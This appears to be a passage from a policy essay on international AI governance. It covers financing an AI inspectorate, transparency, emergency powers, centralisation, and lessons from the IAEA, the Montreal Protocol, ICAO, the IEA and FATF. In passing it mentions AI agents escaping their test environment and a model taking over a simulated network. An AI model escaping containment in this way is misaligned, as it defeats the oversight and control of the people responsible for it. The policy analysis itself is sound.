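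*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give private bodies a larger role, arguing that they can work across borders more easily than governments can. It also argues that the United States should first build a system that works at home, so that it's ready when international cooperation becomes possible. A private certifier could visit data centres in Texas and Singapore without a treaty. But if developers choose their certifier, they can choose a lenient one, so a public body should probably assign the certifier and set its fee.

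### Dues, levies and gifts

The United States and China pay 42% of the UN's regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN’s “major donor syndrome”* (2026). A body that relies so heavily on two members has to worry about keeping both, whatever its voting rules. Dues based on national income are fair and reasonably predictable, but a government can pay late or leave. In January 2026 President Trump pulled the United States out of 31 UN agencies and bodies. That month he also circulated the charter of his Board of Peace, a diplomatic club. According to Mint's *Trump’s $1 billion-a-seat diplomacy club takes aim at the U.N*, its member countries normally serve for three years but can stay longer if they contribute $1 billion in cash. Selling seats raises money quickly, but it would make little sense for an AI inspectorate, which needs the countries that have chips and should also listen to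 many poor countries.

A levy on the industry would depend less on any one government. International funds that compensate victims of oil spills already charge companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. AI inspection needs little money by the industry's standards. A charge of 0.1% on the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November would have paid for Britain's testing institute for about 11 months.

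If a body charges the levy as a fee for each large training run, it loses income whenever it stops one. An annual charge on the chips a company owns would avoid this, though the body would still collect more from a growing industry than from a shrinking one.

Voluntary gifts are the easiest money to get, but they are also the easiest to lose, and donors can decide what the recipient works on. In recent years, members' dues have covered less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget, and donors have chosen the purpose of most of the rest. Gifts from the companies under inspection are worse still. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments and could try another agency if they disliked a rating.

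A body may still have to accept help from companies, since only a developer can give access to its unreleased models. It could accept computing time and model access but refuse cash, and publish what it received. It could also ask members to commit money for several years, so that one angry government could not close it by cutting funding in a single budget.

### What the public has to know

Petropoulos and colleagues make the good point that public institutions often account for every small purchase while nobody can find out why a large programme began. They want secrecy to be the exception in their laboratory, and would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme.

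An AI institution can usually publish the following without helping an attacker:

- its members, votes, income and staff's conflicts of interest
- which models it tested and which developers refused
- the result in general terms, for instance that a model took over a simulated network in 12 of 12 runs
- what the developer or government did about it

Without this information, outsiders can't tell caution from favouritism, as happened with Fable 5 in June.

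Some details are dangerous to publish because others could use them to do harm. These include a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, an unfixed flaw in hospital software and the exact steps by which a model helped someone with a biological experiment. Many need to stay secret only until someone fixes the problem. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous has no such fix, so it may have to stay secret for good.

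It is harder to decide whether to publish results that reveal which developer is ahead, because in the race model they can make a disaster more likely. An institute might therefore promptly publish what went wrong with each AI model but delay detailed comparisons between developers. The delay would be a loss for customers and citizens, who also want to know which AI model is strongest.

When a report has to stay secret, the institute can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, on the day it finishes the report. Changing a single word gives a different code, so if the institute releases the report five years later, anyone can check that nobody has altered it. The hash doesn't show that the report was right, so members' parliaments should have a few people with clearance to read it in the meantime.

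### Acting quickly and knowing when to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes letting the head of the technical staff change the limit on training computation immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

Such an emergency power is hardly necessary for ordinary progress. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, or about 9% in 30 days. A year of deadlock would matter, because it would leave the limit three times too loose. The emergency power is more useful for sudden breakthroughs. The drafters also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

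The 30-day expiry keeps an unelected official from changing the rules permanently, but it also lets either government end an emergency limit it dislikes by waiting. The drafters could instead keep the change in force until both governments reject it, but then one government could preserve a bad limit that the other wanted to lift. The better default depends on the danger, because an unnecessary month's delay costs money, while letting a limit lapse at the wrong moment could do irreversible harm.

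Agreeing in advance on triggers for extra checks, as Petropoulos and colleagues want for their laboratory, leaves less to one official's judgement. Members can debate the checks calmly, before a valuable model is waiting for release. But people can only write triggers for dangers they have thought of. A trigger based on a biology test score would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their test environment in July. Some discretion therefore has to remain, and whoever uses it should have to explain the decision publicly afterwards, leaving out secret details.

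Members also need to be able to leave, because a government that could never leave would hesitate to join, and small members may get most of their influence from threatening to go. But a short notice period is dangerous in a treaty that limits training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, about as long as the 90-day training run used earlier to estimate how many chips a treaty breaker would need. A country could prepare its data centres during the notice period, begin training the day it expired and finish three months later. A year's notice, with inspections continuing throughout, would give the other members more time to respond. The superintelligence agreement adds a stronger deterrent by denying non-members chips that could let them develop superintelligence without supervision.

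Institutions can also survive after they stop being useful. Cihon and colleagues suggest sunset clauses, under which a body or rule ends on a fixed date unless members renew it. These work well for a research programme or a fund, because its supporters have to show results to get it renewed, but badly for a limit on dangerous training, because a country that wants to escape the limit can refuse to renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. An AI treaty needs reviews much sooner than that, but its basic limits should continue if members cannot agree at a review.

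### One central body or several

Nearly three years before ChatGPT was released, Cihon and colleagues asked whether AI governance should be centralised. They found two main arguments for a central body. It would have more power over states and other organisations, as the World Trade Organization has in trade. It would also be cheaper for small countries, which can't send experts to many separate meetings.

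They illustrate the danger of fragmentation with hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to adopt these gases, although they are powerful greenhouse gases and other treaties were trying to limit warming. Countries did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

Centralisation has two drawbacks. First, central bodies are slow to create and can be brittle afterwards. The Kyoto climate treaty took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A failed central body could also discredit better proposals, while a weak one could survive and block them. Second, institutions have to trade off having many members against having strict rules, which is hardest for a central body that is supposed to have both. Separate agreements let a country accept a rule on test environments even if it rejects one on training.

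Cihon and colleagues think two other considerations could favor either one central body or several. With several, states can move a dispute to whichever forum suits them, which may break a deadlock or weaken the rules. Several bodies may also learn to coordinate without another body above them, but in trade this took decades. The researchers conclude that the design matters more than the number of bodies, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

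The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Climate policy already works like this, with separate treaties, scientific bodies, funds and groups of cities. The paper argues that this arrangement suits AI because different institutions can work on different problems at once, each can have the members its problem requires, and work can begin before anyone has negotiated a treaty. It acknowledges that the institutions may leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and that rivals such as the United States and China may set up competing bodies. It cites the governance of cyberspace as a warning of how serious these problems can become.

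The description fits 2026 quite well. The UN has a scientific panel, ten founding members run a testing network, nine states signed the Paris declaration and 29 signed up to WAICO. But that doesn't show that the arrangement is good. Cihon and colleagues suggest watching whether the bodies contradict one another, whether they cooperate and whether they fill gaps. Cooperation has gone reasonably well, for example when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. The gaps are still large, since no international body can inspect a frontier developer.

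Overlap between institutions helps where a second opinion is useful. Suppose a testing institute misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. Three institutes that make independent mistakes would all miss it 2.7% of the time. If all three use the same flawed test, the figure could still be 30%, so the institutes should compare their methods without making them identical. They should also all be free to publish, or a developer could pick the most favourable result. Research benefits from overlap for similar reasons, and a country that can get computing power from two funds still has one if the other closes.

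Some tasks are done less well when several organisations handle them separately. If two chip registries don't compare serial numbers, a company can show the same 3,200 chips to both and hide another 3,200. If five similar escapes by AI agents are each reported to a different body, they may look like isolated accidents. Contradictory definitions let a developer pick the one that suits it. For these tasks the world needs one shared register and one set of definitions, even if several organisations use them. Each government also needs a single contact for emergency warnings, since an official who learns at night that an agent has escaped shouldn't have to work out which of four organisations is responsible.

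A central body can also end up with conflicting jobs. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it usually put promotion first. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. Belfield would divide the international work on AI among separate institutions, but his version of the IAEA would still both spread access to AI and check safeguards. A country that fails an inspection might threaten to leave the access programme, and officials proud of the programme's membership would have a reason to overlook the failure. If the two jobs went to agencies with different heads and budgets, both agencies could still use the same chip register.

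## How far the historical analogies carry

The break-up of the US Atomic Energy Commission is a reason to separate the promotion of AI from its inspection only if combining the two roles made the commission a lax regulator and would do the same to an AI agency. Many proposals for new AI institutions rely on similar analogies with older bodies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, credits the IAEA with building trust through inspections and technical assistance, and suggests that AI governance could learn from the IAEA how to make compliance credible.

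An argument like this has to show three things:

1. The old institution worked.
2. It worked because of the feature the proposal copies.
3. AI shares the conditions that the feature depended on.

The IAEA's mixed record may weaken the case for using it as a model for AI, although critics usually focus on the differences between uranium and software. The agency missed Iraq's secret programme, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of five security agreements, adds that Iran's came to light only in 2002. Many states also had reasons other than inspections to do without the bomb. Some differences between the technologies matter only for certain kinds of inspection. Chips aren't radioactive, for example, so an inspector can't find hidden ones with a radiation detector but can still check serial numbers.

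### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The works cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

Her central finding is that the analogy can be useful even if AI isn't much like nuclear technology. It supplies concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an adaptation of nuclear deterrence in which no power tries to dominate through AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. It also supplies warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because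 their secrets would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for the research. Finally, the analogy makes bold plans easier to discuss, because serious people in 1946 considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

This is a good reply to the objection that the analogy is useless because AI is software. But a warning has to pass much the same test as a recommendation. Ord's warning applies only if AI secrets leak about as fast as atomic secrets did. The plans of 1946 show that a radical idea can get a hearing in a crisis, but they don't show that it would work.

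Hatz's selection of works also favours the analogy. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably excluded writers who concluded that nuclear history teaches us nothing about AI. So the review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of how much it helps them.

Hatz finds that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and that several prefer to combine parts of different international bodies. The studies of domestic regulation are more optimistic and recommend practices from nuclear power and aviation, such as requiring operators to show that a risk is below an agreed level and to report near misses. The difference makes sense because a government can impose these practices on its own companies without persuading a rival state.

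### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful treaty that AI researchers cite. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974. Governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention, but according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*, doubts about the science made the early negotiations very difficult.

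In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments set no limits on CFCs, but they promised to cooperate on research and allowed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to start negotiating a protocol. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* argues that governments could act immediately because they had already done the preparatory work through the convention. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

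The first version of the Montreal Protocol was fairly mild. Industrialised countries had to freeze and then halve their production and use of five CFCs, and freeze three related chemicals. Developing countries got ten more years. Members could not trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Governments agreed to a full phase-out only in 1990, and a fund to help poorer members began work in 1991. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) reports that the fund has since supported projects worth more than $4.2 billion and that the treaty has 198 parties. According to the International Science Council, the parties have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

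Three panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol. One assesses the ozone layer, another assesses the effects of its depletion on people and nature, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reports on what could replace each chemical in each use. Under its UNEP terms of reference, the third panel should have 18 to 22 members and may not recommend policy. Neither AI panel does quite this job. A technology panel for AI could tell a hospital whether an agent with no internet access could manage its appointments, and at what cost. It would need experts from industry, as the ozone panel did, and strict rules on their conflicts of interest.

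People disagree about why the treaty worked. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits its narrow scope, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus, available substitutes and help for poorer countries. The consensus is the most doubtful of these, because aircraft were still measuring chemicals over Antarctica when governments signed. The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor, whose book the International Science Council summarises, think the members succeeded by experimenting and reviewing the results. The timing supports their view, since the strict rules came after the signing.

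Industry's interests mattered too. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, Adil Najam of Boston University points out that DuPont alone made a quarter of the world's CFCs. The leading producers faced growing competition from countries such as India and Mexico, and expected to switch to substitutes faster than their new rivals could. Their interest in gaining an advantage over these rivals helped get the ozone treaty adopted. Yann LeCun worries that big AI companies will act on a similar motive and shape rules to keep out competitors.

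Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol to support an international halt to advanced AI outside their proposed consortium. But the gases that the protocol restricted could be replaced, since another gas could keep food cold just as people wanted. A clinic can likewise replace a frontier model with a modest translation model, which the consortium would allow. A government that wants an advantage over its rivals from having the strongest AI in the world has no substitute. The analogy therefore supports rules against practices such as testing agents on an open network, which are dangerous and have safer alternatives, much better than it supports a general halt.

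### Safe skies, late audits

Civil aviation is the best example of design in advance. In November 1944, during the Second World War, 54 of the 55 states that the United States had invited met in Chicago. By 7 December, 52 of them had signed a convention on international flight, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the convention created. Ten subcommittees had drafted technical rules on matters such as airworthiness and air traffic control "in a few short weeks", as IFATCA's *Back to the Future* puts it. The delegates had a 1919 aviation convention and 25 years of international airline flights to build on.

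The delegates expected governments to take a long time to ratify the convention, so they also created a provisional organisation. It operated from June 1945 until the permanent one replaced it in April 1947. Countries that want an AI incident register could likewise open a provisional one while their parliaments consider a treaty.

ICAO lacked a way to check on its members. In 1992 its assembly expressed concern that some states might have trouble supervising their airlines. ICAO introduced voluntary audits in 1996 and compulsory ones in January 1999, according to its *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Warwick, an aviation journalist reporting in 1998, described the audits as the organisation's first "enforcement" powers.

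Trager, Harack and colleagues want an AI organisation to certify countries in a similar way. The audit power they would copy came 54 years after the Chicago Convention. Flying had become far safer by then, so audits can't have been the main cause of that improvement. Better engines and navigation helped, as did airlines' desire to keep their passengers. Shared standards probably helped too, but states had a strong reason to adopt them, because a pilot landing in a foreign country has to understand the controller. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell its model abroad without following the same containment rules as its competitors.

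### Two bodies founded in a hurry

The International Energy Agency (IEA) shows how fast rich countries can act when a crisis hurts them. Arab oil producers began their embargo in October 1973, and governments signed the agreement that set up the agency on 18 November 1974, according to the IEA. The agency had 17 founding members and was based at the OECD in Paris, so governments didn't have to build an organisation from nothing. Members agreed to keep emergency stocks of oil and to share oil in a severe shortage.

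The agreement set the trigger for sharing at a 7% loss of supply. In 1979 the Iranian revolution caused a smaller shortage, and the agency did not activate the system even though oil prices more than doubled. Its members later agreed on a more flexible way to release stocks, and took their first collective action in January 1991, during the Gulf War. The founders had written a precise rule for another embargo, and it did not cover a panic over prices. An emergency trigger for AI that describes the July break-in could likewise fail to cover a different kind of emergency.

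The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was faster still. The G7 created it at a summit in July 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. Within a year its 16 members had agreed on 40 recommendations, and in 1991 they began to monitor one another, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). They added terrorist financing to its mandate after the attacks of September 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. The mandate remained temporary until 2019, and by then the task force and its regional partners covered 205 countries and territories.

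No treaty obliges anyone to follow the task force's recommendations. But the task force names countries with weak rules, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. Local businesses that need those banks then have a reason to demand better laws. A club of countries could similarly name states that let AI developers skip containment, and cloud companies elsewhere might refuse to serve those developers.

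The task force seems to have been much better at getting countries to pass laws than at stopping crime. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. The task force's pressure also works best on countries that need American and European banks. An AI club could probably pressure a small state that rents foreign computing power, but it could hardly pressure the United States.

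### The cases side by side

The table adds four bodies from earlier sections. The last column gives the time from an official proposal, or from the shock that led directly to the body, until the body or treaty began to operate.

| Case | Scarce physical input | Activity visible from outside | Owners | Agreed danger | Shock | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Large accelerators | Yes | States | None at issue | None sudden | About 5 |
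| IAEA | Uranium and plutonium | Partly | Mostly states | Yes | Hiroshima | About 4 from Eisenhower's speech, 11 from the Baruch Plan |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | None | Mostly | Both | Disputed | None sudden | About 1 |
| Intelsat | Rockets and satellites | Yes | Both | None at issue | Gagarin's flight | About 4 |
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs from a few producers | Mostly | Mostly companies | Disputed at first | Ozone hole | 7 to 8 |
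| ICAO | Aircraft and airports | Yes | Both | Yes | Second World War | Under 1 for the provisional body, about 2.5 for the permanent one |
| IEA | Oil | Mostly | Both | Yes | Oil embargo | About 1 |
| FATF | None | No | Mostly companies | Yes | None sudden | Under 1 |
| Advanced AI | The best chips | Only large training runs | Mostly companies | Disputed | July 2026 break-in | Under 2 for the UN Panel; no inspectorate yet |

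No historical case matches AI in every respect. Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium, because it requires scarce equipment that inspectors can look for. Copying a finished model is more like laundering money, which private parties can do out of sight. The IAEA is therefore a good analogy for proposals that deal with training, but a poor one for proposals that deal with copying.

The bodies that were set up fastest required little of their members at first. The climate panel wrote reports, the task force wrote recommendations, and the International Energy Agency helped importers with a problem they already had. None of them required a great power to give up something it wanted. A treaty limiting frontier training would, so the 11 years from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA are a better guide to how long it might take than the International Energy Agency's 13 months.

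### How much time there is

If governments began to set up a body in December 2026, it would exist by January 2028 at the energy agency's pace, by May 2029 at the permanent aviation body's, and by September 2031 at CERN's. A treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would arrive in about 2034.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one to two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. If it takes only one to two years, even the energy agency's pace would probably be too slow. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. All the institutions in the table could be ready by then. But the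 survey is three years old, and dangerous systems could arrive well before machines can do everything, so it would be unwise to rely on having 20 years.

A body can also take years to become useful after it opens. The energy agency took 16 years to carry out its first collective action, and the aviation organisation took longer to get compulsory audits. But AI governance began before December 2026. The UN Panel already publishes reports and the testing network has existed for two years, so governments could expand these faster than they could found new bodies.

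### The bodies nobody copies

The older bodies in the table were all founded and are all well known, which makes founding an institution look easier than it is. In 1948 more than 50 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress never approved it, and President Truman gave up in 1950. Instead, a temporary tariff agreement from 1947 governed much of world trade until 1995. Few people now propose the International Trade Organization as a model for AI, but its history may be a better guide than the bodies in the table to how ambitious charters fare in Washington.

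Looking only at successes also hides which approach succeeds more often, because very different success rates can produce the same list of successes. Suppose history contained four successful bodies that their founders designed in detail and eight that began with loose rules. If founders had tried detailed designs five times and loose rules forty times, detailed designs would have succeeded 80% of the time and loose rules 20%. If they had instead tried detailed designs forty times and loose rules ten times, the rates would be 10% and 80%.

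Studying a single case closely doesn't solve this. Hatz notes that other researchers have pointed out that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that nuclear history is only one case. For example, we can't test how the Soviet Union would have responded to a better offer in 1946.

### Designed at the start or repaired later

Most of these bodies had a purpose, members and a way of making decisions from the beginning. Many of the powers that people now want to copy came later:

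| Body | What the founders fixed | What members added |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Checks on submitted material | Wider searches for secret sites, after Iraq |
| Montreal Protocol | Partial cuts, trade bans and regular reviews | Full phase-out, a fund and a procedure for rule-breakers |
| ICAO | Technical standards | Compulsory audits, after concern about weak supervision |
| IEA | Emergency sharing with a fixed trigger | A more flexible response, after the 1979 price shock |
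| FATF | A temporary mandate on money laundering | Monitoring, new subjects and permanence |

This counts against the idea that governments must get an AI institution right before they found it. It counts equally against the idea that they can wait, because the repairs were quick mainly where an organisation already existed. When the ozone hole appeared, diplomats already had a convention and a mandate to negotiate. If they had begun only then, the protocol would probably have come later.

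The ozone treaty also lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through an "adjustment", which binds all of them without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each government must ratify. According to UNEP, the first adjustments took effect in 1991, and the amendment agreed at the same meeting took effect in 1992. An AI treaty could let members lower a computing threshold by adjustment but require an amendment to regulate a new activity. Even adjustments might be too slow, given how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation that developers need.

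These failures left time for repairs, because Iraq's programme never produced a bomb and the ozone layer can recover. A permanent loss of control over AI would leave no such time, so an inspectorate meant to prevent one would need its main powers from the start.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for that. Its inspectors had broad powers when it took effect in 1997, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. But its negotiators could learn from the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas but provided no inspectors, and from Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s. AI negotiators have less experience to draw on, with only a few years of voluntary testing and one summer of break-ins.
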